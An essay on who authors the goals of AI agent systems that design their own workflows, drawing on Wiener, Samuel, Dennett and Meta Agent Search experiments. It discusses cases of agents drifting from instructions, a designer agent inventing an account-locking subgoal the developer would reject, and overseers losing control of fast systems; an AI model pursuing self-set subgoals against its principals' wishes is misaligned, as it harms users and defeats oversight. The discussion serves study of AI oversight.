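# Who sets the goals of AI agent systems that design their own workflows

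## Self-designed agent workflows and the question of whose goal they serve

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and take steps toward a task, often with tools such as a search engine or a command line. When several agents share a task, a workflow sets out which agent does what and in what order, what each one receives from the others, and who checks the result. People used to write workflows entirely by hand. Researchers have since built programs that write a workflow, test it and try to write a better one. In 2026 both Anthropic, an AI company, and GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, released tools in which a language model writes the workflow for a job the user describes.

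The language model inside an agent is a foundation model, a large trained network that many different programs can call. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as this model plus a scaffold of prompts (the written instructions), memory, tools and control logic. The model retains nothing between calls, so a program can change how an agent behaves either by retraining the model, which is slow and expensive, or by rewriting the scaffold. Most systems that design their own workflows rewrite the scaffold and leave the model unchanged.

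*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. This distinction is hard to apply when a model writes the code paths, because the resulting script runs like a workflow even though a model chose every step in it. It is more useful to define a workflow broadly, as the prompts, tools, order of steps and division of labour that join several agents or model calls into one process, whoever wrote them.

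### Four agents and a bug

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. The shop's developer has four agents. A planner reads the bug report and the code and finds that the payment button accepts a second click and the payment server accepts a second request for the same order. One coder repairs the button while another repairs the server. A reviewer reads both repairs, runs the shop's tests, and approves the work or returns it with objections.

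In the simplest version, the agents cannot message each other, so the developer writes every hand-over. She pastes the bug report into the planner's window, then copies half of the plan to each of the two coders, adding a line about which files to leave alone. She passes their repairs to the reviewer and brings back the objections. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a real case, in which Groth recalls pasting bug reports from a customer-support conversation into a new coding conversation and trying to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

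Relaying work between the four agents by hand is tedious, but it means that a developer who knows what the repair is for sees every instruction. If a coding agent starts redesigning the whole checkout page, she notices at the next hand-over and doesn't pass the work on. Because she handles every hand-over, hardly anyone would think to ask whose goal the agents serve.

Now let a program write the hand-overs. The person or program that assigns work to the agents and combines their results is the orchestrator, and so far the developer has filled that role herself. She could give it to a fifth agent. Groth began to do this at the end of August 2026, with one orchestrator per project that builds nothing itself, opens a separate conversation for each piece of work, and coordinates them. (Groth still wrote the rules that the orchestrator follows, a detail that will matter below.)

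She could also have a model write the whole arrangement as code before the work starts. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the user describes a task, the model writes a script that starts and coordinates many agents, and a separate program runs the script in the background. According to Anthropic's documentation, this differs from an ordinary orchestrator because the plan is in the script instead of in a model's turn-by-turn decisions. GitHub announced much the same feature for its Copilot assistant in *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026). Copilot users can write the script themselves or have Copilot write it.

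Or she could have a program search for a good workflow over many attempts. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave this job to a "meta agent", which designs other agents. It writes a new agent in code, tries it on test problems, and stores it with its score in an archive, which it consults before writing the next one. Some systems have no separate designer. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

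These arrangements differ in how long the program's decisions last. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as self-evolving only if its updates persist and change how it behaves afterwards. By that standard, a script that a model writes for one bug and then throws away is not self-improvement. That seems right about improvement, but the throwaway script matters as much as a saved one to the question of whose goal the group serves, because in both cases a program decided who would do what.

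The developer now types one sentence, "stop the double charges", and a program determines the rest. It may split the job among nine agents, drop the reviewer, or add an agent that writes new tests. She may never read the messages that pass between the agents. Does she still set the group's goal, or has she only started the process? Her sentence is the only thing in the system that a person wrote about the purpose of this repair, but it is a very small fraction of the text that the agents act on.

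### The goal, the subgoals and the procedure

Part of the difficulty goes away once one stops using "goal" for three different things.

The collective goal is the outcome that the agents' joint activity serves, which here is that each customer pays once per order. A subgoal is one agent's assignment. Here, one agent has to make the button ignore a second click, another has to make the server refuse a duplicate request, and a third has to look for faults in the repairs. The procedure is the order of steps, the checks, and the number of times the reviewer may send work back before a person has to look at it.

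The procedure, the subgoals and the goal can each change while the others stay the same. If the program tells the coders to write a test before changing the code, the procedure is new but the goal is the same. If it finds a third fault and starts a third coder, it adds a subgoal, but the goal is still for customers to pay only once. The same planner, coders and reviewer, working in the same order, could also serve a different goal, such as making the refund button harder to find, and you couldn't tell from the structure of the workflow.

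Subgoals can conflict even when the agents agree on the collective goal. One pattern that Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria recommend in Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) pairs each working agent with a second agent whose only job is to attack the first one's output. The reviewer in the bug-fixing group does roughly this. Someone who saw only the reviewer's instructions might think it was meant to sabotage the group's work.

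When someone reports that a system "sets its own goals", the system has often chosen only subgoals or a procedure, and the report is true only in that weaker sense. This is not always so, but the formal definitions in the research literature make it very easy to assume that it is.

Gao and colleagues write a task as a pair (*E*, *g*), where *E* is the environment, including the user, and *g* is the goal, for example a user's request. They write the agent system separately, as

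Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ})

Here Γ is the control flow, that is, which agent acts when and who works with whom. For each agent *i*, ψᵢ is the foundation model, Cᵢ is the context (its prompt and memory), and Wᵢ is its set of tools. Self-evolution is then a function *f* that takes the current system, the record τ of what it did, and the feedback *r* that it received, and returns a new system:

*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′

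The collective goal is *g*, the subgoals are in the prompts inside Cᵢ, and the procedure is mostly Γ. Because *f* returns only a new Π, *g* formally stays the same even if a system rewrites every component it has.

However, that follows from the notation and is not evidence about any real system. Agents can act on *g* only as it reaches them, which is largely as text in a prompt. That text belongs to Cᵢ, which *f* may rewrite. The developer's sentence can stay unchanged while the versions that the coders receive move further from it. Shihipar and Bidasaria describe a mild form of this within a single long session, which they call goal drift. Each time the model summarises its earlier work to save space, it can lose details, including instructions about what to leave alone.

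Gao and colleagues also define a utility function *U*, which scores the system's performance on a task and can include things the goal may never have mentioned, such as completion time. They want the strategy *f* that maximizes the total of *U* over all tasks. Strictly, then, *U* directs the changes, and *g* affects them only through *U*. If the developer wrote the sentence stating the goal and someone else wrote the scoring, it is no longer obvious which of them set the goal.

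### Seven parts, and who wrote each

One way to make the question answerable is to ask it about each part of the system separately. Hu and colleagues divide the automated design of agents into three components: a search space (which agents the program can express), a search algorithm (how it explores them) and an evaluation function (how it scores them). This division may be enough for engineering, but it is too coarse to identify who made each decision, because "search algorithm" covers several decisions that different people, or a person and a program, could have made.

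*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design (2025)* describes the design loop as a short algorithm. It starts with a set of training examples and a small library of ready-made agents, which go into an archive with their scores. In each round, a rule selects some archive entries to show the designer agent, which then proposes a new agent and debugs it. The evaluator, meaning the tasks and scoring rule used to compare candidates, scores the new agent, and both the agent and its score are added to the archive. The loop ends after a preset number of rounds.

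No line in that algorithm records what anybody wanted, so a reader has to infer the purpose from the examples and the score. A list of parts therefore has to begin with the stated objective and keep it separate from the evaluator.

The rule for making a change is also easy to confuse with the rule for choosing which version to build on. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics? (2026)* describes the division in evolutionary terms, with the program that proposes changes supplying variation and everything else supplying selection. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, also separates the two and lists the ways a system can build on earlier versions. It can always revise its latest version, which gives a single chain; branch from any version in the archive, which gives a tree; or combine lessons from several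 lines of descent. A person who never edits a prompt can still shape the outcome considerably by deciding which old versions the system builds on.

That gives seven parts. Here is the table for the bug-fixing group, assuming the developer has handed the workflow to a designer agent and lets it practise on old bugs first.

| Part | In the bug-fixing group | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | "Each customer pays once per order" | The developer |
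| Task data | Forty old bug reports from the shop | Customers; the developer chose which |
| Evaluator | Share of those bugs for which the shop's tests pass after the repair | The developer; former colleagues wrote most of the tests |
| Workflow | Planner, coders, reviewer and the hand-overs between them | The designer agent, from the developer's first version |
| Rule for making changes | "Read the latest failures and rewrite one hand-over" | The developer; the foundation model fills in the rest |
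| Rule for choosing what to build on | Start from the best-scoring version in the archive | The developer |
| Stopping rule | Thirty rounds | The developer |

The last column must be filled in separately for each system, and the answer is rarely just "person" or "program". Even in this small case, most of the tests that now determine which workflow is kept were written by people who left the company years ago and had never heard of double charges. The rule for making changes is one sentence long, and how the designer agent interprets it comes entirely from the model's training, in which the developer had no part.

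In commercial tools, the vendor also writes some of the rules that direct the agent. Claude Code, for example, has a command with which the user types a completion condition, such as that all the tests in a certain folder pass. One model then works toward it, and after each turn a second model reads the conversation and returns a verdict of not yet met, met, or impossible. Anthropic's documentation notes that the second model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only by what the working model has put into the conversation. The user writes the objective, and the second model interprets it under rules that Anthropic wrote. The user and Anthropic both determine when the run stops, since the user can add a limit such as twenty turns, and Anthropic decided that a verdict of "impossible" also ends the run.

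A developer's name in the last column means less if the system can later replace what she wrote, so it also helps to note for each row whether the system can do this. The line between what a system can rewrite and what stays fixed is its editable boundary. In the table above, only the workflow lies inside it. The outer loop, at least, is usually fixed. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, human researchers write the algorithms that improve an agent's prompts, and those algorithms do not change as the agent learns. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one exception. It puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes into one program that can edit both, which brings the rule for making changes inside the boundary. In its main experiments, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed outside the boundary.

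*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI (2026)*, another survey, cites an analysis of coding agents according to which people used to engineer step-by-step prompts and now engineer the loop (its trigger, goal, verification, stopping rule and memory). If that is right, a developer who stops writing hand-overs may still be specifying other parts of the workflow listed in the table. Whether those parts determine the goal still needs checking.

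The first check is to decide what makes someone the author of a group's goal, since typing a sentence may not be enough. The table can then be filled in for the main kinds of system: those with a separate designer agent, those that rewrite their own code, and those in which a model writes the workflow during the task. Once the authors are named, one can trace which rows determine the direction of the changes and look for goals that no person wrote in any row. Whether the collective has a goal of its own and who should answer for the goal it pursues come last, because both questions depend on knowing who wrote what.

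## What makes someone the author of a group's goal

Calling the developer the author of the bug-fixing group's goal could mean any of four things. She may have been the first to specify the goal (origin). She may be able to change the goal by changing her mind (control). She may accept the goal as her own, so that she would object if the group dropped it (endorsement). Or she may be the one who has to justify the goal when somebody complains about it (answerability).

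While she copied every message between the agents by hand, all four seemed true of her, and nobody needed to tell them apart. But they can easily be true of different people, even in an office without AI. Suppose a customer complains about paying twice, and the developer's manager forwards the complaint, asking her to fix it. The goal came from the customer. The manager can call off the repair. The developer thinks the shop has far worse bugs and fixes this one only because it is her job. If the bank asks why the shop spent a week on this instead of on fraud, the shop's owner has to answer. The customer, the manager and the owner each have some claim to have set the goal, while the developer, who does all the work, has hardly any.

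The tests can disagree because they depend on different kinds of fact. Origin depends on history, so we can usually establish it from old messages and logs. Control depends on what would happen if somebody changed their mind, and logs of what did happen are only indirect evidence of that. Endorsement depends on somebody's attitude. Answerability depends on rules, such as an employment contract or a consumer law, and a rule can make a person answerable for a goal she did not choose and cannot change.

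Tracing a goal back to its origin also requires a stopping point, because the customer's wish not to pay twice has earlier causes. It seems reasonable to stop at the earliest person whose wish or wording still determines what would count as success.

### Wiener and Samuel on what comes out of a machine

People argued about whether a machine's goals belong to its programmer long before language models existed. In May 1960 the journal *Science* published a warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines). In September it published a reply by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM who had written its checkers program. Samuel had a personal interest because Wiener's main example was checkers.

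Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a game-playing program that learns. The simplest version scores every legal move on factors such as pieces gained and mobility, gives each factor a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. The learning version stops from time to time to find the weights that best fit the games won so far, then plays on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours, it was clearly better than the person who had programmed it. People had listed the factors, but no person had chosen the weights, and Wiener concluded that these machines had escaped the completely effective control of their makers.

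He objected to the popular saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and above all to the inference that people could step in at any time and change the machine's policy. He allowed that people may eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it did.

Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his body. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output has a similar problem. He can switch the factory off, but he may still go bankrupt because he learns about the unsold bottles six months after he should have stopped production.

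Samuel replied that the popular saying was correct. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or derive from the programmer's. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Malfunctions aside, a machine does only what its instructions provide for.
2. Any intention it seems to have is therefore one that the programmer specified in advance, or one that the machine derived from those by rules that the programmer specified.
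3. A program may also change these rules, or change the way it changes them, and one machine may even design another. It can do so only after somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
4. However many levels there are, then, the chain of derivation begins with a person.
5. So the intentions are the programmer's, and the machine has none of its own.

The first four steps are hard to fault for a checkers program of 1960. Step 3 also fairly describes a designer agent, though it predates such agents by more than sixty years. The problem is the inference from step 4 to step 5.

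Suppose the developer tells the designer agent to "stop the double charges" and writes the rules it works under. The agent then gives one coder the subgoal of locking the account of any customer who sends two payment requests within a minute. This stops double charges and derives from her instruction by her rules, as Samuel requires, but she would be horrified to find it. Calling the subgoal *her* intention because it followed from her intention assumes that she authored whatever derives from it, and nothing in steps 1 to 4 supports that assumption.

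Samuel has a partial defence. He called the derived intentions "subsidiary", which distinguishes them from the ones the programmer specified, and the conclusion he cared about most, that machines have no will, could still hold. But even if the program is not the author of the account-locking subgoal, the developer may not be either, because the subgoal may have no author.

Step 5 looks much better when a program derives subgoals and keeps each one only as long as it serves the goal above it. If the developer changes her sentence to "warn customers before a second charge", such a program drops the account lock, because the lock no longer serves anything. In another program, the lock may have entered the archive as part of a high-scoring workflow, and later versions may keep copying it however she changes her sentence. The lock has the same origin in both programs, but it still depends on her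 only in the first. Samuel's argument needs this continuing dependence, but he showed only where the goals came from.

Unpredictability weakens Samuel's argument less than one might expect. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) denies that a programmer could accurately predict what a program will do if it analyses its own performance, diagnoses its failures and changes itself. Samuel could accept this. Someone who tells a courier to take whichever road is clear cannot predict the route, but she is still the one who set the errand.

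Foundation models raise a harder problem for step 2 of Samuel's argument. In the checkers program, one person wrote the factors and the learning rule, so "rules specified by the programmer" had a definite meaning. How a designer agent interprets its instructions depends on its model's training, and no individual chose the training text line by line. People did specify the training procedure, but if that is enough, "specified" covers whatever comes out of a procedure that somebody started, and step 2 is true of almost anything. It also becomes unclear who "the programmer" is. The developer, the vendor and the people who trained the model all gave instructions at some stage, and Samuel's argument provides no way to choose between them.

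Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests, because Samuel was mostly arguing about where a machine's goals come from and Wiener about control of the machine. Wiener even urged people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, which assumes that people put it there. In one of his examples, a machine learns to fight from war games. If people write rules for winning that differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

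In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on a 1952 paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) quotes the younger Wiener as saying that the danger lay in our own stupidities and shortcomings, built into a machine, and not in any independent will. By 1981, Samuel thought Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified, since computers had done so much good. That may have been a fair judgment of the computers of the time, but it does not weaken the argument about speed, which concerns machines whose owners cannot follow what they are doing in time to intervene.

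### A robot that guards a sleeper

Samuel's position has a more general form in philosophy. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather or a goal is about a state of affairs. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. John Searle argued that the same is true of computers. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) summarises his view as saying that a computer's intentionality is parasitic on the programmer's, while ours is intrinsic. If Searle is right, a program has a goal only in the way that a list has a meaning, and the goal really belongs to whoever wrote the program.

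Dennett (1988, first published 1987), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, tested this view with a story in which you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by sleeping in a capsule for four hundred years. You could leave the capsule in one well-chosen place, but you couldn't move if that place became dangerous. So you have the capsule built into a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger. Nobody will be awake to direct the robot, and other sleepers' robots will compete with it for the same resources. It therefore has to judge its own situation, decide which robots to cooperate with, and form its own projects, some of which may be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade yours to give up its mission.

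A defender of original intentionality must say that all these projects belong to the robot only derivatively, however clever it becomes, because they trace back to your wish to survive. Dennett accepts that they are derived and applies the same reasoning to people. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for their genes. If being designed by something else makes the robot's goals not fully its own, then our goals are not fully our own either, because natural selection designed us. In a passage that Nanay quotes, Dennett writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. Most people will not conclude from this that they have no real goals, and Dennett argues instead that a goal can be both derived and real.

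The usual reply is that our intentions can't derive from natural selection because it has none. You had a plan before your robot existed, but talk of what genes "want" is only a metaphor. Nanay agrees that the difference is real but thinks Dennett could accept it if selection explains human minds the way a programmer's design explains a program, which Nanay then argues is doubtful.

The doubt comes from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who holds that selection only removes things. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only one has a useful new trait. The one without it dies, and the other has a daughter who also has the trait. The daughter has it because it arose by mutation in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death did not affect whether she got it. Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain traits when it is cumulative, meaning that each round of changes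 builds on what the last round kept. Nanay says that Dennett's argument works only if a very controversial claim in the philosophy of biology is true, and he does not take a side between Sober and Neander.

Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, was dumbfounded that philosophers had dismissed the idea of survival machines, because the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He can be right about the biology without his critics being wrong. Hardly anyone disputes that natural design produced human bodies, but there is a dispute over whether this makes human goals derived in the same sense as a robot's.

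For goal authorship, we need only Dennett's more modest point that where a goal came from does not settle whose it is now. The wider debate over intentionality, about whether a goal means anything by itself, can stay open, because a goal could be fully meaningful and still be one that somebody else set. The sleeper passes the origin test but completely fails the control test, because she cannot change the goal while she is asleep. A developer who starts a thirty-round search in the evening and goes home is in a milder version of the same position until morning.

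Dennett's essay also makes the point with a vending-machine part instead of robots. The factory builds the part to recognise American quarters and labels it accordingly. Somebody then ships it to Panama, where it works just as well on the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight. Nothing inside the part has changed, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. Its job now depends on the people who chose to install it there, whatever the factory intended.

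The argument between Sober and Neander also matters for agent systems. In a system with an archive, a program proposes new workflows, and a person may have written only the rule that decides which ones survive. If selection only removes workflows, that person's rule explains which ones are left but not why any of them has its traits. If cumulative selection explains traits, the person helped to shape every later version, because each one starts from something the rule kept. Neander's side seems stronger for these systems, since the program usually reads the surviving versions before it proposes the next.

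### Plans that somebody else designed

A group of agents is more like a workforce than like the sleeper's single robot. Philosophers of shared action disagree about how much the members of a workforce must care about what they are doing together. Michael Bratman's influential account starts from small cases, such as two friends painting a house, where each intends that the two of them paint it. Scott Shapiro, a philosopher of law, argued in *Massively Shared Agency* (2014) that the account does not fit large organisations, where many members work for the pay and some don't care whether the organisation succeeds.

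On Shapiro's account, such a group can still act together if it shares a plan. Roughly, this means that somebody designed the plan as a way for the group's members to carry out the activity, the members can find out what it requires of them, and each accepts their own part, which includes not getting in the way of the others. Nobody has to accept the aim. Two hired painters who dislike each other and don't care about the house can still paint it together, one scraping and one painting, because the owner planned the job and is paying them to do it.

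This removes one reason to doubt that the developer sets her group's goal. The goal can be hers even if the agent that repairs the payment button has no attitude toward double charges. Employers' goals are likewise their own, although very few employers have goals that every employee endorses.

The owner of the house wanted it painted, and she also worked out who would scrape. If she had hired a contractor to do the planning, the contractor would have written the whole plan, but the goal would still have been hers. On the face of it, a designer agent is a program that does the contractor's job, so the developer is no longer the author of the plan but is still the author of the goal.

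A human contractor knows that the plan is for painting a house, and so can design it with the painters in mind. The comparison is weaker here because it is unclear whether a program has anything in mind in this sense, and Shapiro was writing about human planners. Perhaps it is enough that the program picks each step because the step leads to the outcome described in its prompt. If not, the developer has to supply the missing understanding, and she can hardly supply much of it for a plan she has never read. The more permissive reading seems better, because the agents can follow a plan equally well whether or not its designer had anything in mind. This reading makes the program itself a planner, but that falls far short of what a whole group would need to count as an agent.

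A more practical difficulty is that vague instructions leave part of the goal for someone else to decide. If the owner says only "make the house look nice" and the contractor chooses dark green, part of the aim has come from the contractor. "Stop the double charges" is less vague, but it doesn't settle how a workflow that repairs the payment system should treat a customer who really does want two identical orders, or one who pays half with a gift card and half with a bank card. Whoever decides these cases is partly deciding what the goal is, so the goal's origin is a matter of degree. One way to sort these decisions is to show them to the developer. She might see a decision as one way of doing what she asked, or she might say she had never settled that question. In the second case, the program supplied part of the goal.

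### The charter that nobody rewrote

For example, a founder sets up a charity and writes its charter, which commits it to giving free legal advice to tenants who cannot afford a lawyer. Some years later she retires, leaving a board of trustees with the power to amend the charter. The trustees hire managers, who over twenty years rewrite every procedure, including who answers the phone, which cases come first, how long a lawyer spends on each, and how the charity judges its staff, but nobody changes the charter.

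The goal is still the founder's by the origin test, even though none of her procedures remain. The only doubt is whether its words still mean what she meant. If "advice" used to be an hour with a lawyer and is now a leaflet, the managers have supplied some of the goal's content by changing what the charity counts as advice.

Control of the charity's goal passed to someone else when she retired. If she changed her mind tomorrow about whom the charity should help, nothing would happen. The trustees can amend the charter, but whether they control the goal depends on whether an amendment changes what the staff do. Suppose they extend the charter to people who own their homes. If the managers then retrain the staff and rewrite the questions that callers have to answer, the trustees control the goal. But the staff follow procedures that never refer to the charter, so the managers could also file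 the new charter and carry on as before. In that case the managers control the goal, even though they didn't write it.

Wiener's comparison with Roman slavery fits this second version. Roman slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could have both completely. He thought a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have controlled his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. The managers have a similar advantage over the trustees because they know how the place works.

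Endorsement is the least informative test here. A manager who cares deeply about tenants and a successor who came for the salary could run identical procedures and give the same callers the same help. Their difference in motive would probably show only in cases the procedures did not cover. The test is even harder to apply to a program, because philosophers disagree about whether a program can accept a goal as its own.

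Answerability is the most orderly of the four, because the law assigns it to positions. The regulator and the donors can demand an explanation from the trustees, and the trustees can demand one from the managers, but no one can demand one from the founder. If a designer agent replaces the managers, the trustees have no one in that position to question. They are still answerable for procedures they neither wrote nor followed, which is one way to create what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

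The bug-fixing group is in the charity's position once a designer agent has rewritten its workflow, with the developer's sentence as the charter:

| Test | The charity | The bug-fixing group |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The founder | The developer, except where her sentence left a question open and the designer agent settled it |
| Control | The trustees if the procedures follow the charter, otherwise the managers | The developer if a new sentence would lead to a different workflow, otherwise whoever wrote the parts that the workflow does follow |
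| Endorsement | The founder, and any trustees, managers and staff who share the aim | The developer; disputed for the agents |
| Answerability | The trustees and managers | The developer and her employer |

When the tests disagree, control should count for most in deciding whether people still set a system's goal. Origin cannot distinguish a system that people direct from one that they merely started, because the founder will always have written the charter. A contract can make someone answerable even if they have no influence. A developer who finds her original sentence still at the top of the file knows only where the goal came from, which fits either version of the charity.

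She can also try the control test herself. She replaces the sentence with one that calls for different work, such as "customers can undo any charge within an hour", lets the system redesign its workflow, and compares the two results. If the new workflow still only guards against double charges, something other than her sentence is setting the goal, and the forty old bug reports are a likely cause. If the workflow changes in the way she asked, she has good evidence of control, at least over differences as large as that one. She has to understand both workflows well enough to tell them apart. A developer who can't is like Wiener's patient, who has healthy muscles but lacks the feedback needed to control them.

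## Workflows found by a separate designer agent

In the simplest self-designing systems, the designer agent is separate from the agents that do the work, and its own code does not change. Hu and colleagues made this a distinct research area, and later experiments with agents that rewrite themselves use a fixed designer as a baseline.

The search space mainly determines how much the designer agent can decide. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, rewrites an agent's prompts but cannot add a reviewer or change who works first, because the workflow is fixed. Hu and colleagues used program code as the search space. Python can express any procedure that a computer can carry out, so in theory the search can reach every possible arrangement of prompts, tools and steps, though in practice it covers only the designs that a language model writes in 25 or 30 attempts.

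In the experiments, the evaluation function measured only how well an agent answered the questions, though it could also have measured cost, speed or safety.

### Meta Agent Search

Their search algorithm, Meta Agent Search, runs like this:

1. The researchers put several hand-written agents into the archive with their scores. One of these asks the model to reason step by step before answering, and another has it criticise and correct its own answer.
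2. The designer agent receives the whole archive, a short description of the task, and fewer than 100 lines of supporting code. It returns an explanation of its idea, a name for the new agent, and one function that takes in a question and returns an answer.
3. The designer checks its proposal twice. The first check asks whether the design is interestingly different from those in the archive and whether the code has mistakes. The second compares the code with a list of common errors that the researchers had collected.
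4. A program runs the new agent on validation questions, which have known answers. If the code crashes, the designer sees the error message and tries a repair, up to five times.
5. The new agent and its score go into the archive, and the next round begins.

The researchers prompt the designer to maximise the score by proposing "interestingly new agents". Nobody defines "interesting", so its meaning comes from the model's training. The archive keeps every design, so the designer can later borrow an idea from one that scored badly.

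Hu and colleagues describe this borrowing in an experiment on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows some grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They took small puzzles, at most five cells by five, and used 20 to score designs during the search and another 60 for testing. The search ran for 25 rounds. GPT-4 was the designer, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 did the work inside the agents. (Both models are now several generations old.)

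The round 3 design wrote several answers, improved each one and combined the best, a pattern that later designs tended to reuse. Round 5 brought in feedback from several sources. Round 11 added "experts" that each judged a single trait, such as simplicity, and round 12 added a module that commented as a person would. None of the last three ideas scored well at first, but the best design of the run combined them.

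In that design, the agent uses GPT-3.5 to write five programs that might solve the puzzle and keeps those that get at least one example right. One module gives human-like feedback on each program, and three others comment on its efficiency, readability and simplicity. The agent then revises each program three times and bases its answer on the best three.

The highest-scoring design solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, while the best hand-written agent solved 8.0%. That is about eight puzzles out of 60 instead of five, and some of the gap is probably luck because 13.7% was the highest test score among all the designs. The design's lead also depended on GPT-3.5, the model used in the search. When Claude Sonnet replaced it, the design scored 38.7%, slightly below a hand-written agent's 39.3%, although another design from the same search reached 48.3%.

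ARC gives full marks to any program that fills in the right grid, however unreadable its code, so the designer agent had given one module a subgoal, readability, that no person had set. The published code also has a step that can hardly work as described. To remove repetition from the comments, it splits them into single words and keeps one copy of each, which in Python also loses their order. The module that revises the program therefore receives its advice as a jumbled list of words. A human reviewer would surely have rejected this step, but the search used only the score of the whole workflow.

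The gains were larger on two other benchmarks. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, the best design scored 79.4 out of 100 and the best hand-written agent scored 65.8. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in many languages, the figures were 53.4% and 39.0%. The designs were only three or four points ahead on tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions, a problem no workflow can fix.

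When the search started with an empty archive instead of examples written by people, it did somewhat worse on three of the four benchmarks but much better on the maths problems, scoring 67.5% instead of 53.4%. The people who wrote the starting examples evidently influenced what the search found, and sometimes made the results worse.

### Does the designer learn from its archive?

The account of rounds 5, 11 and 12 is a reconstruction of one run, though it makes Meta Agent Search look like steady evolution. GPT-4's training data included a great deal about feedback and expert roles, so it might have produced the same combination without seeing the earlier attempts. Testing this would require hiding those attempts from GPT-4 and checking whether its designs get worse.

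*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* reports such an experiment. GPT-4o designed agents for GPT-3.5 over 30 rounds, on the same four benchmarks. In one condition it saw every earlier design, as in Meta Agent Search. In another it saw only the seven hand-written agents it had started with, and in a third it saw the seven best agents so far. These are the test scores of the agents that did best in training, averaged over three runs:

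| What the designer agent saw | MGSM | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier design | 41.2 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-written agents | 51.8 | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents so far | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| No designer (best hand-written agent) | 38.4 | 49.0 |

Showing the designer all its earlier work was worse than showing it none. With the full archive, the gain over the hand-written agents on MGSM was less than three points, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported more than fourteen. The small difference between the other two conditions means little, because there were only three runs and their scores varied a lot. A stronger designer might make better use of a long archive than GPT-4o did.

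This weakens the case for crediting later workflows to whoever wrote the rule for keeping old ones, which depends on the designer building on what it reads. In these experiments, the designer seems to have built on very little of it. The designs probably came more from the model's training and the seven hand-written examples than from anything the search had discovered.

The study also checked whether the designs differed enough to be useful together, for instance by having one agent answer questions that another tends to miss. The agents overlapped a lot in which training questions they got right, especially when the designer saw only the best agents so far. Agents from the full-archive condition overlapped least, but the measure also gives low overlap to agents that fail at everything. In each condition, about 95% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 90 agents.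 Chance accounts for some of this, because two of the benchmarks are multiple choice and 90 attempts will usually include the right letter. An archive of 30 workflows may therefore give a developer far fewer than 30 real alternatives.

Then there is the cost. Suppose the search costs *C*₀, the designed agent costs *c*_d per question and answers a share *p*_d correctly, and the hand-written agent has *c*_h and *p*_h. After *n* questions, each correct answer from the designed agent has cost (*C*₀ + *n*·*c*_d) / (*n*·*p*_d), compared with *c*_h / *p*_h for the hand-written one. The two are equal when

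*n* = *C*₀ / (*c*_h·*p*_d/*p*_h − *c*_d)

If the denominator of this fraction is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. For example, if a hand-written agent costs 1 cent per question and is right 60% of the time, a designed agent that is right 72% of the time must cost less than 1.2 cents per question for its extra accuracy to be worth the price. A $15 search would pay for itself after 15,000 questions if the designed agent cost 1.1 cents per question, but never if it cost 1.3 cents.

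Designed agents cost more to run on average. The study found that the search would break even after about 15,000 questions on two benchmarks, DROP and the general-knowledge test, and only when the designer ignored its earlier designs. On the other two, no amount of use would have recovered the cost of the search. Hu and colleagues had spent $300 to $500 on each search run, mostly on testing the candidates. An online shop with forty old bug reports would need another reason to run such a search, which it may have if a wrong repair costs much more than a few cents.

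### AFlow

*AFLOW* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the weakness of Meta Agent Search to its archive. As the prompt fills with complete old workflows, the model has more difficulty picking out what is relevant. AFlow records individual edits in a tree, so the designer sees only what happened to the workflow it is about to change.

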